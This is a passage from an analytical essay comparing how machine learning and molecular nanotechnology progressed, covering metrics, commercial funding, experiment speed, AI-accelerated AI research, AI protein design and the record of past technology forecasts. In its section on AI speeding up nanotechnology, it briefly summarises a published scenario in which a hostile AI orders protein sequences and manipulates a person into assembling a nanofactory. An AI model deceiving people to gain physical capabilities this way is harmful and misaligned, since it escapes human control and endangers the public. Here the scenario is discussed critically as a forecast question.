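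Scores probably helped most by making quick experiments more useful. When each attempt takes months, as it did for the Nottingham group working on diamond, a better way to rank attempts saves very little time.

### What nanotechnologists chose to reward

Molecular nanotechnology did have a public target. In November 1995 the Foresight Institute announced the $250,000 Feynman Grand Prize, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the rules. The winner must build a robotic arm that fits inside a cube 100 nanometres wide and can move to any sequence of positions within a 50-nanometre cube, accurate to 0.1 nanometres. The arm must make at least 1,000 accurate motions a second for a full minute. The winner must also build a device that fits inside a 50-nanometre cube, adds any two 8-bit numbers and shows the answer as a pattern of raised bumps on an atomically flat surface. The winner must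 supply 32 copies of each device, some of which the judges will destroy in testing.

One minute of the arm's work is 60,000 motions. The automated microscope at Oak Ridge, which made about 900 moves in 25 hours, would need ten weeks to make that many. Foresight Institute's *Feynman Prizes* still lists the Grand Prize as unclaimed. New Electronics' *Will the Feynman Grand Prize be won after 20 years?* reported that a team at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had done work relevant to the adder but had not built one.

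A prize like this gives no credit for partial progress. CBN's carbon placements don't count under the rules because a laboratory microscope is far larger than the 100-nanometre limit. Two teams that both fall short also can't tell which is closer. The prize money was less than one six-hundredth of the budget of the project that first placed carbon.

The Foresight Institute also awards two annual prizes of $5,000, one for theory and one for experiment, to the researchers whose recent work has most advanced molecular manufacturing. Its judges have recognized important researchers early, choosing the protein designer David Baker twenty years before his Nobel Prize and Fraser Stoddart nine years before his. But the winners work on unrelated problems, from DNA to computer simulation, so the list doesn't show how much the field has advanced each year.

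In 2007 the Foresight Institute and Battelle, a non-profit research organisation, published a *Technology Roadmap for Productive Nanosystems*. A roadmap can help a funder decide what to develop and in what order, but no laboratory seems to have regularly published measurements of its progress against this one. In 2014 Open Philanthropy staff looking into the subject asked Adam Marblestone, then at MIT, what signs of progress to watch. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Adam Marblestone on August 27, 2014* lists his answers, which include building in three dimensions, cheaper and more varied raw materials, larger products made with the same precision, and tiny programmable factories. These are sensible signs, but only the cost of materials and the size of products have units of measurement.

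Marblestone thought the work would be fairly easy to track because it would appear in open scientific journals. He was largely right about DNA, the route he favoured, but wrong about mechanosynthesis, where the most important work was going on inside a company that for years published patent applications and few papers. He also pointed out that scientists have a strong incentive to publish something new. A shared task, by contrast, rewards a 1% improvement on the previous result, which a chemistry journal would probably not publish.

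Without a measure of progress in molecular nanotechnology, even forecasts were hard to compare. In 2015 Drexler and Chris Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that, with enough money and agreement on a route, atomically precise manufacturing powerful enough to change society might be possible within a decade. Moriarty, Jones and Marblestone expected it later. Open Philanthropy could not tell how much they disagreed, because "atomically precise manufacturing" had no precise definition. In machine learning, Epoch AI guessed that some Tier 4 problems might remain unsolved for decades, and within fourteen months the guess was clearly wrong.

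### Three things to count

The experiments of 2025 and 2026 suggest three measures of progress: the yield of each step, the number of atoms placed per hour, and the size of the largest structure in which every atom has a chosen place. *Nanosystems* gave ambitious figures for the last two.

| Measure | Figure in *Nanosystems* | Where it stands | Is there a series over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield per step | Errors rare enough that checks are seldom needed | 84% to 100%, apart from 54% for carbon on bare silicon | Not yet. There are many values, but nearly all come from one company within about a year |
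| Placements per hour, per tool | More than 3.6 billion | About 1.5 molecules on copper at Oak Ridge | No, because each group moves different atoms on different surfaces |
| Largest structure | A kilogram in under three hours | For mechanically placed carbon, a chain of four atoms, or 18 atoms in separate pairs | Barely. It runs from one hydrogen atom in 2017 to the carbon of 2026 |

Yield is the most promising of these. CBN's papers report attempts as well as successes, so they already avoid the fault that Adamczewski and Bloom found in AI companies' announcements. The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is the carbon tool's yield, which was 54% on bare silicon and 93% on silicon prepared with hydrogen.

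Smaller improvements would be expensive to detect. To have an 80% chance of showing that two yields, p₁ and p₂, really differ, at the usual 5% level of significance, an experimenter needs about

n = 7.8 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

attempts with each version of the tool. For 54% against 93%, n is only 16. For 93% against 95% it is about 2,200, or 4,400 in all, and at ten minutes an attempt one microscope would have to run day and night for a month. An image-recognition program can sort 100,000 test pictures in minutes. The steady accumulation of 1% gains that Liberman described is therefore out of reach for mechanosynthesis until the attempts become much faster, though large gains are easy to see now.

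A contest in prediction might be more practical. Theorists disagreed for years about whether simulated diamond tools would work, and before 2025 they had almost no experimental results on placing carbon to check their predictions against. CBN's hundreds of recorded placements could serve as the hidden answers, as unpublished protein shapes do in CASP. Entrants would receive a tool molecule and a surface and predict what ends up where, and how often. CBN would have to agree, since it releases its data only on request. The referee would also need reliable answers, and an STM image does not identify the atoms it shows.

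## What did each early result pay for?

Early results in machine learning often helped pay for later ones, because companies could sell programs that still made many mistakes. In molecular nanotechnology, knowing that a tool works 93% of the time does not pay for the next one.

### Selling a machine that half works

In 1996 NCR, which makes equipment for banks, began using a neural network from Yann LeCun's group at AT&T in its cheque-reading machines. Banks considered an automatic reader worthwhile if it could read half of their cheques with no more than 1% errors, because clerks could read the rest. In one test on business cheques, the AT&T system read 82% correctly, misread 1% and left 17% for a person, so it was already a good product.

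In advertising, even smaller gains make money. Each time a search engine that charges by the click shows an ad, it earns, on average, the advertiser's bid multiplied by the chance of a click. A $2 bid on an ad that 1% of viewers click brings in 2 cents per showing, while a 50-cent bid on an ad that 5% click brings in 2.5 cents. A program with only rough estimates of click rates will still choose more profitable ads than a ranking by bid alone, and better estimates bring in more money. Each time viewers click or ignore an ad, they also provide a new labelled example for training the next model.

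Web search, machine translation and speech recognition likewise attracted users before they worked well. Someone who wants the gist of a foreign web page will put up with clumsy sentences.

An assembler that gets half its bonds right is harder to sell than a machine that rejects some cheques. A clerk can see which cheques were rejected and type in the amounts, but nobody can cheaply find and fix a wrong bond inside a molecular part. Placing atoms is also expensive. If a microscope and its staff cost $1 million a year and placed one pair of atoms every ten minutes without a break, each placement would cost about $19, so only products that need very few placed atoms could bear the cost.

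### What atomic precision has sold

Quantum devices are products of this kind. In 1998 the physicist Bruce Kane proposed a computer that would store information in single phosphorus atoms inside silicon. No technology could then place the atoms. According to Schofield and colleagues, researchers first did so in 2003, using an STM to strip hydrogen from chosen sites. Researchers have since made gates that link two qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits. Joseph Lyding of the University of Illinois, who developed the hydrogen method, considers it fast enough for this work because even a few qubits are valuable.

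The method is far too slow for making ordinary chips. Lyding estimates that it can write at most about 1,000 nanometres a second while keeping atomic resolution, and that the best light-based chip-making machines are about a hundred billion times faster. Engineers are developing arrays that could put ten million tips over one wafer, but even these would be orders of magnitude too slow.

Partial atomic precision has some value, but the market for it does little for molecular manufacturing. Quantum researchers need phosphorus or arsenic atoms inside a clean crystal, so they pay for better ways to pattern hydrogen and to bury the atoms under fresh silicon. Some of this helps everyone who uses scanning tunneling microscopes, and CBN works on the same hydrogen-coated silicon. But a quantum laboratory has no reason to pay for tools that place carbon mechanically.

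The most widely used commercial result was an accident. While removing hydrogen from silicon with an STM, researchers found that deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, was much harder to knock off. Lyding and colleagues suggested putting deuterium in ordinary transistors to slow the damage caused by fast-moving electrons, and several major chip-makers now do this. The process needs deuterium gas but no microscope, so the chip-makers' spending on it doesn't fund better atom placement.

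Electron microscopes have a larger market. Their beams can move atoms in thin materials, and researchers have used them to move single atoms in graphene. Laboratories buy these microscopes mainly for imaging, and spent about $3.7 billion on them in 2021. People who want to move atoms therefore benefit from improvements that others paid for, much as neural-network researchers benefited from gamers' spending on graphics chips. But the benefit is much smaller, because forecasters expect the market to grow only about 8% a year.

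Drexler expected early, simple machines to find buyers too. His 2015 list includes filters with precise pores, fuel-cell membranes, catalysts, DNA readers and sensors, though he thought the platform itself was the most exciting product. Many of these need huge numbers of parts. A square centimetre of membrane with a pore every 10 nanometres has 10¹² pores. One device that made a pore every minute would need 1.9 million years to finish it. A milligram of the machines he proposed would contain about 10¹² devices, so each would need to make only one pore. A DNA reader or a sensor is a better first product, because a single precise part might be useful.

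### The lean years of neural networks

Research grants, rather than sales, kept work on neural networks going until 2012. Few companies sold neural networks, though the cheque readers were an exception. In the 2000s, the programs that chose advertisements mostly used simpler methods, such as logistic regression, which gives each input a single weight and adds up the results. AlexNet came 23 years after the convolutional networks of 1989, and CBN's first experimental paper came 39 years after *Engines of Creation*. Decades without products are therefore weak evidence that an idea is bad.

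Companies that had grown by selling products based on other methods could use neural networks as soon as they worked. By 2012 Google had data centres, engineers, and millions of users whose spoken commands provided recordings to learn from, and that year it put neural networks into Android's speech recognition. Chip-makers look like the equivalent for atomically precise construction, because they have customers, factories and a constant need for smaller features, but they would need a much faster tool before they could use it.

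### How long one experiment takes

A small machine learning experiment costs about $10. Training a language model with 100 million weights (N) on 2 billion tokens (D) takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, by the formula C ≈ 6ND. One data-centre GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second, rented at $3 an hour, would finish in three hours and twenty minutes.

For a long time, machine learning researchers were slower than their computers. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports an Anthropic researcher's recollection that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code. Making a quantum device by STM can easily take weeks. Researchers first mark the silicon so that they can find the device again, then clean it, coat it with hydrogen and draw the pattern. They let in phosphine gas and heat the sample so that the phosphorus settles into the crystal.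 Then they bury the device under fresh silicon, which has to grow slowly, at around one layer of atoms a minute, so 50 nanometres takes about six hours. After that they take the sample out of the vacuum, locate the device, attach metal contacts and cool it down to measure it. Usually they learn whether the atoms ended up in the right places only from these electrical measurements.

Suppose one idea in twenty improves the result by 1%, and the improvements multiply. A researcher who tests 250 ideas a year, one every working day, will find about twelve improvements and end the year about 13% ahead. A group that tests one idea a fortnight will find about one and end the year about 1% ahead. Real improvements don't all combine this neatly, and the easy ones come first, but the gap between the two fields is so wide that correcting for this would hardly change the comparison.

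Molecular nanotechnology designs could be tested quickly in simulation, but the results changed with the simulation method, as they did for the germanium tool on diamond. In machine learning, the computer run is the experiment itself, and scaling laws help researchers predict the results of large runs from small ones. CBN found that the yield on one silicon surface was a poor guide to the yield on another.

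CBN's main advance over the Nottingham group was arguably faster trials. Its researchers can easily replace a tool and clean the build site, so they could count hundreds of attempts where Nottingham got a few images. But to test a new *kind* of tool, chemists still have to design and make a new molecule.

Automation could shorten other experiments. Schofield and colleagues include an account of electron-beam work at the University of Tennessee, where researchers estimate that an automated microscope could carry out hundreds of steps a second, while a human operator needs seconds for each step.

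### Copying someone else's result

A laboratory can repeat another's machine learning experiment by downloading the code, the data, and often the trained weights. Google researchers published the transformer design in June 2017, and a year later OpenAI had used it to train its first GPT model without having to send anyone to Google to learn a manual skill.

Microscope work depends heavily on manual skill. In the same roadmap, scientists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology call the STM tip "an area of artform", because no one can make two tips that are identical atom for atom. The Tennessee group notes that only a few laboratories know how to move atoms with electron beams. Its members hope this will change now that microscope makers let users control the instruments with Python programs, which laboratories can share. CBN's molecules have a known structure, which in principle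 makes its method easier to copy than one that relies on a hand-prepared tip. But another laboratory would need the molecules and a similar microscope, and CBN was slow to publish.

The leading AI companies also no longer publish full details of how they train their best models, and they keep private some findings that they would once have published. Open exchange therefore helps to explain the spread of deep learning in the 2010s better than it explains progress at the frontier in 2026.

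### Tools that help to make better tools

A language model can help build its successor because much of that work is writing programs. The most detailed estimate of how much this helps is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed its staff. Most of the team concluded that, on tasks with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

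Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Part of the speedup may only reflect a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025.

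METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Models do not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on their own. Most of the benefit comes from people who use AI to test more ideas. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Readers can't check the attribution to AI, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material is key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's stated aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, but the public has to rely on METR's judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential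 RSI in 2027*, concludes that no known bottleneck would prevent further acceleration, but regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The conclusion about bottlenecks is therefore much weaker than the one about the recent pace.

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that coding tools alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

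Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of progress would require a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Progress comes from more compute and from better algorithms. If each normally contributes one unit a year, doubling the total from two units to four without extra growth in compute means that algorithms have to contribute three. Progress in algorithms in turn depends on both researchers' labour and the compute available for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally:

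progress in algorithms ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)

Tripling progress with the same compute then takes nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine to allow for uncertainty, then raises the estimate to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which is close to Cotra's estimate but may be a coincidence. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed square root. If the exponents were two thirds for labour and one third for compute, tripling progress would take only about five times the labour.

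Drexler expected a similar loop, in which assemblers would build better assemblers. In his 2015 version, soft machines working in liquid would make components for machines with stiffer materials, smaller building blocks and finer control, and those machines would make the next generation. He drew this as a path on which capability rises with complexity, without dates or rates.

AI could help improve AI while it was still a poor researcher. If a model does half of a researcher's work ten times faster and a person does the rest at the usual speed, the whole job takes 55% of the original time. A mechanosynthesis tool would help in the same way if it could make even a few parts of a better tool, but so far it makes none. Chemists make CBN's tool molecules by ordinary synthesis, engineers build its microscopes, and nothing the tools have placed on silicon can serve as a part of either.

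### Customers or investors?

Customers pay for only part of AI's progress. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Its adjusted operating costs were therefore about $20.9 billion, and customers covered just under half of them.

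| Company and quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating loss | Share of costs that revenue covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, second quarter | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion (adjusted) | 40% |
| OpenAI, third quarter | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion (adjusted) | 48% |
| Anthropic, third quarter | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion | 97% |

OpenAI's position is somewhat worse than the table suggests because its adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Including that pay lowers the share to 43%. Anthropic's revenue also looks larger in comparison because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

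At Anthropic, then, customers come close to paying for everything, including the compute used to answer their questions and train new models. Most of OpenAI's revenue now comes from businesses, and only a small part comes from advertising, which paid for much of earlier machine learning. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ads were on track in August to bring in $1 billion a year, about 2% of the $50 billion annual rate that the company gave for September.

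Investors pay the rest because they expect later models to earn much more. Expectations brought money to nanotechnology in 2000 too, but AI investors can also see sales rising. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Growth has since slowed. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and about 47% in the third, though the third-quarter pace would still multiply revenue nearly fivefold in a year.

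How long OpenAI will need its investors depends mostly on how fast its revenue grows. Between the second and third quarters, its revenue rose 49% and its costs, excluding stock-based pay, rose 24%. If both rates continued, revenue would overtake costs in about a year. But in the second quarter, revenue had grown only 18%. At that rate, with costs still rising 24% a quarter, the loss would grow every quarter, and OpenAI could keep up its spending only as long as investors were willing to cover the loss.

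## Can AI now speed up molecular nanotechnology?

Ray Kurzweil's date for full molecular nanotechnology, about 2025, has passed, while AI has improved quickly. Many people who still expect both therefore now think that advanced AI, rather than molecular nanotechnology, will come first, and that it will then work out how to build an assembler. AI has already become very good at designing proteins, and Drexler's 1981 paper proposed starting with protein design.

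### Designing a protein

Drexler correctly argued that engineers could design new proteins before anyone could predict how natural ones fold. In 2003 Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and colleagues designed Top7, a protein with a fold that nobody had seen in nature, and its crystal structure closely matched their design. Accurate prediction of natural folds came in 2020 with AlphaFold 2, a neural network that DeepMind trained on about 170,000 known structures. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper.

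Neural networks then made design much easier. Baker's group published one called RFdiffusion in 2023. To train it, researchers took known protein structures, added random noise to the positions of the amino acids, and taught the network to remove the noise. To design a new protein, they start with amino acids in random positions, perhaps around a chosen spot on a virus. The network moves the amino acids a little at a time until they form a plausible protein that fits the spot. Another network picks a sequence that should fold into that shape. AlphaFold then predicts a shape from the sequence alone, and the researchers discard any design where the two shapes don't match. They order genes for the rest, and bacteria make the proteins.

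This works very well for proteins that hold one shape or bind to one partner. Laboratory tests have confirmed designed binding proteins for more than 200 targets. Designers have also made hollow particles from four kinds of protein. The largest are 100 nanometres across, as large as the box Drexler proposed in 2015 for assembling small building blocks.

UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) describes RFD4-Proteina, a model that Baker's institute and Nvidia released in October. The model's success rate on computational tests is five to ten times that of earlier models. A doctoral student used it to design a pesticide-degrading enzyme in a few days, and the enzyme works many times better than an earlier one that took months.

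Computational scores can still mislead designers. The Institute for Protein Design's *The Communal Brain Behind RFD4-Proteina* (2026) describes a change to the method that raised the scores. Designers then noticed that some of the new proteins contained overly long helices, a fault the scores did not reflect. The team traced these to the training data and filtered them out.

### Enzymes and a walker

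An assembler needs proteins that make and break bonds, which are harder to design. In *Computational enzyme design by catalytic motif scaffolding*, Braun, Tripp and colleagues (2025) began with four amino acids that do the chemical work in an enzyme other researchers had improved through many rounds of laboratory evolution. Their program built new proteins around those four. They chose 36 designs and managed to make 35, of which 32 (91%) sped up the intended reaction, which splits a molecule in two.

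Only seven designs, or 20%, met a stricter standard, which was to work faster than a single well-placed amino acid could without the other three. The best design split one molecule every 28 seconds, about five million times faster than the reaction runs unaided, whereas Drexler wanted each device to carry out a million reactions a second.

These results are still a large advance. In May 2025, *De novo design of ATPase based on a blueprint* described making highly active enzymes by computation alone as an unsolved problem. Seven months later, one of Braun and colleagues' designs nearly matched a version of the original enzyme that had been extensively evolved in the laboratory. Some zinc-containing enzymes designed with RFdiffusion2 do even better, and GeekWire's *UW Nobel winner's lab releases most powerful protein design tool yet* describes that tool's enzymes as nearly on par with natural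 ones. The review *Bridging Algorithms and Biocatalysis* is more cautious, noting that designed enzymes are generally less efficient than natural ones and that design works best for reactions scientists have already studied closely.

Machines that move are harder still, because one protein has to use energy to switch between several shapes in the right order. AI contributed little to the best recent example. *Clocked stepping of an artificial protein walker along a DNA track* (Nilsson, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-legged protein called Tumbleweed. Each foot is a bacterial protein that grips a particular DNA sequence only when a particular small molecule is present. The track repeats the three sequences in a fixed order. The researchers bathe the walker in two of the three small molecules at a time, so that two feet hold on. When they change the pair, one foot lets go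 and the free foot grips the next site, 16 nanometres along. Reversing the order of the solutions makes the walker go backwards.

Tumbleweed, an artificial protein motor, can walk about 100 nanometres at about one nanometre a second, according to Paul Curmi, who led the Australian side of the work (Xinhua, 2026, *Scientists in Australia reveal first artificial protein motor capable of directional movement*). Kinesin, a natural motor protein in our cells, covers several hundred nanometres a second. Tumbleweed also depends on people changing the liquid around it, and the next goal is to get it to walk on its own (Sellergren, 2026, *Researchers mimic life's own engines*). Nilsson and colleagues joined well-understood natural parts because designing flexible parts that work together from scratch is still so difficult. *De Novo Design of Light-Powered Protein Motor Domains*, a 2026 thesis from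 Baker's university, simplifies the problem by designing only the part that turns light into movement.

### Why proteins were the easier case

Protein designers had two advantages that researchers in mechanosynthesis lack. Their neural networks could learn from the protein structures that biologists had spent half a century measuring, nearly all of them products of evolution. The designers could also test many designs at once, because a cell will make almost any protein whose gene it receives.

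CBN's papers on mechanosynthesis report 739 counted attempts across a handful of reactions, all on silicon. That is far too little data for a neural network to learn to predict which bond will break when a new tool touches a new surface. Each new kind of tool is also a molecule, and chemists have to work out how to make it.

Simulations could supply some of the missing data. Networks trained on quantum-mechanical calculations can estimate the energy of a group of atoms thousands of times faster than the calculations themselves, but they reproduce the calculations' errors. Standard methods often misjudge the strength of a bond by 0.1 electronvolts or more. In CBN's carbon placement, the two bonds that compete to break differ in strength by only about 0.06 electronvolts, so an error of 0.1 could reverse the prediction. Such small differences can decide the outcome because heat supplies only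 about 0.0003 electronvolts at 4 kelvin. More accurate methods exist, but they quickly come to need too much computing time as the number of atoms grows. AI may find better methods, which would help mechanosynthesis more than faster versions of the present ones.

### The work outside the computer

The computational physicist who reviewed diamond mechanosynthesis in 2023 doubted that AI would speed it up dramatically. A program learning the board game Go can play a hundred thousand games a minute, the physicist wrote, but laboratory workers have to order parts, prepare samples, maintain equipment and find out why the last experiment failed. The forecast covered about a decade and assumed no sudden explosion in AI's abilities. At the time, AI mostly helped the physicist with code and funding applications. It can now do far more of the research, but experiments still require physical work.

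| Part of the work | What AI can speed up | What stays slow |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a tool molecule | Suggesting candidates and ways to make them | Making and purifying the molecule |
| Simulating a reaction | Estimating energies quickly | Checking estimates for unfamiliar chemistry |
| Running the microscope | Recognising atoms, choosing moves, spotting a damaged tip | The speed at which the tip can safely scan |
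| Preparing the surface | Scheduling, and noticing faults early | Pumping, baking, heating and cooling |
| Choosing the next experiment | Using all earlier results at once | Waiting for those results |

AI could still help a great deal by reducing the number of experiments. Suppose a new tool takes six months to develop, including one month for design, and one tool in ten works. A working tool then takes 60 months on average. If AI cut the design time to nothing, the average would fall only to 50 months. If AI also chose designs so well that one tool in two worked, it would fall to ten months, even if the laboratory work were no faster. Protein design improved in much this way. Braun and colleagues needed to test 35 proteins, where earlier methods often required large screening campaigns. To do the same for mechanosynthesis, AI would have to make good predictions, which depend on data that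 barely exist.

### The case for a short wait

Kurzweil expects rapid arrival because he thinks machines that improve their own intelligence until it far exceeds ours could quickly solve the remaining engineering problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a more specific scenario in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, in which a hostile AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then persuades somebody to mix the proteins. The mixture forms a crude nanofactory, which builds tougher machines. The scenario follows Drexler's 1981 plan, except that an AI does the engineering.

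The scenario needs no microscope or vacuum chamber and avoids most of the waiting, since anyone can already order a gene. It also starts with the kind of design AI does best. Yudkowsky has since mostly stopped calling the tougher machines "diamondoid", because the word drew attention to the lack of any known way to build diamond mechanically. His record on dates is poor (in 1999 he expected nanotechnology by 2010), but that has little bearing on this argument.

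The weak point is the step from proteins to tougher machines, which nobody has taken. The physicist asked why a floppy biological arm would hold a reactive tool better than a computer-controlled microscope does. Simulations suggested that two of the germanium tools proposed for building diamond would fuse if their tips met, and that one tool could pull hydrogen off another. A crowded factory would have to keep its tools apart, whether people or AI had designed them.

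One reader replied that the real question was what a million superintelligent AIs could do in a few years if a cooperative country carried out their experiments. The reader thought they might do far more research than people ever have, and put the chance of some very powerful nanofactory at about 50%, but only 5% for one made of diamond-like material. The physicist answered that an AI that relies on human laboratory workers can work only as fast as they do, and one that replaces them would first need an automated laboratory, which would take people years to build. The reader thought a year or two might be enough. Neither had much evidence, and the reader called the 50% a wild guess.

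Drexler now writes mostly about AI. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes advanced AI as a large collection of services for particular tasks, including design and engineering, that need not form a single agent with its own plans. His 2015 proposal for molecular machines is more modest than what Yudkowsky has in mind. In it, soft machines in liquid attach ready-made blocks to chosen sites, an approach well suited to AI protein design. Designers can already make the frame and parts that bind to one another, but they still need a motor that runs by itself and a tool that makes one chosen site reactive.

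### If the mistake was in the design

In Soft Machines, Richard Jones argues that AI's usefulness depends on why the field stalled. If politics held it back, AI might well deliver molecular nanotechnology quickly. But it isn't clear that AI will help if Drexler's followers drew the wrong lessons from biology, by trying to build stiff machinery where cells use random motion and stickiness.

This is a good objection to the idea that AI will simply finish the designs in *Nanosystems*. It is less convincing against AI in general, because a sufficiently capable AI could recognise a bad approach and abandon it. So far, AI has helped most with the approach Jones prefers, by designing proteins that fold by themselves and work in water despite constant jostling.

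An AI that extended biology's methods might produce remarkable medicines, materials and perhaps artificial cells, but not the nanofactory Drexler described. Another reader of the physicist's review pointed out that soft machines make mistakes at every step and need other machines for repair and recycling. The reader thought ordinary chemical reactors would be hard to beat for making products that don't have to copy themselves.

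### The Matter Compiler

Atomic Machines, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, already markets the idea of AI that makes machines from code. *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a 50-microsecond switch* (Popa, 2026) reports that the company announced itself on 7 October 2026 after six years of secrecy. It has raised $250 million, more than the budget of the CBN project that first placed carbon mechanically. The name of its system, the Matter Compiler, comes from Neal Stephenson's science-fiction novel *The Diamond Age*. Its founder, Jeff Holden, who created Amazon Prime and was later Uber's chief product officer, described the company's mission on X as "on-demand, universal command of matter" (Holden, 2026).

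Despite the names, the company builds machines whose smallest features measure a few microns, rather than assembling them atom by atom. A micron is 1,000 nanometres, so these features are thousands of times wider than a small molecule, and a silicon cube five microns across contains about six trillion atoms. The company's first product is a relay for AI data centres. The company says the relay opens in 50 microseconds, about 1,000 times faster than a conventional one.

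Holden says that the system measures the part after every operation and lets it continue only if it is within specification. AI adapts to errors, runs its own experiments on the hardware and learns from the results. Atomic Machines' *The Matter Compiler* describes the aim as going from a written request to a finished device, cutting design cycles from years to weeks or days. A molecular factory would also need to check parts after each operation, but this is much easier at the scale of microns, where instruments can measure a part directly. If the company succeeds, it will show that AI can run a flexible factory, but it will provide little evidence about whether AI can find reactions that join atoms reliably.

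### What to watch for

The clearest early evidence for the optimists would be an AI that proposed new tool molecules, predicted their yields on untried surfaces before anyone had tested them, and was right several times in a row. A yield of 99.9% would be another good sign. A laboratory could check it roughly with a thousand attempts, which would take about a week at ten minutes each.

On the biological route, the result to look for is a designed protein machine that runs on its own fuel and attaches chosen blocks at chosen sites on a solid surface. If such a machine then built a stiff part that worked outside water, it would supply the step missing from Drexler's plan since 1981, and a short wait for molecular nanotechnology would be much more believable.

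Jones's doubt would look stronger if AI-designed proteins, including motors and efficient enzymes, kept improving every year but nobody used them to build anything hard. The physicist's doubt would look stronger if AI outperformed people at every part of the research done on a computer, but laboratories still added only a few mechanosynthesis reactions a year. That second test would be fair only if somebody spent serious money on the experiments. If AI companies and governments left the microscope work to one banknote-printing company, slow progress would be weak evidence about what AI could do.

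## Which speculative technologies arrive on time?

Machine learning and molecular nanotechnology differ in too many ways for us to tell from these two cases alone which differences mattered. Old forecasts give a larger sample. Several people have counted how many inventions on old lists of predictions turned up, and economists have tested how well anyone could have predicted the prices of technologies already on sale.

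### A hundred inventions by 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely to arrive before the century ended. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade each forecast on a five-point scale. A forecast passed if its average grade was at least "Okay", meaning a good prediction that had come true.

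In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) reports that about 45% of the forecasts he graded passed. The highest grades went to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. Of the four lowest grades, two went to human hibernation, one to nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and one to inexpensive defences against ballistic missiles.

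Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with at most 50% in any other field. The groups are small because the hundred forecasts are split among nine fields. If the computing group had eleven forecasts and nine came true, then 36 of the other 89 did, or 40%.

The economist John Kay (1998) wrote in *The future is not what it used to be* that someone who extended the trends of 1966 in materials, transport and drugs would have expected far more progress than happened. Airliners, for example, fly no faster now than in the 1960s, although aircraft had been getting faster for half a century before that. So a forecast could fail even when it followed an established trend. Kay found that the same method would have predicted too little only in electronics. Albright suggests that computing stayed on trend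 because falling costs made experiments cheaper, so more people could contribute, and their work lowered costs further.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind the list. They described the 25 "less likely" possibilities on a second list, including true artificial intelligence and practical fusion power, as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%, so Muehlhauser reasons that they must have put everything on the main list above 83%.

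### Three per cent or fifty?

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how well thoughtful people predict the future when it isn't their job, so he paid a small firm, Arb Research, to score predictions from the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers. His article *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the counts for predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead. The last column is a harsher calculation from the same counts.

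| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the ambiguous | Share right, counting them as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that people in 2014 would read documents and books on their phone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two off the ground. Karnofsky calls the three writers mediocre as a group but not hopeless, which seems fair as a judgment of their imagination. That judgment is less informative about timing, because most of the predictions had no date and Arb Research filled in the writer's average. Only 18 of the clearly resolved predictions were difficult, technical and dated, and 11 of those were right.

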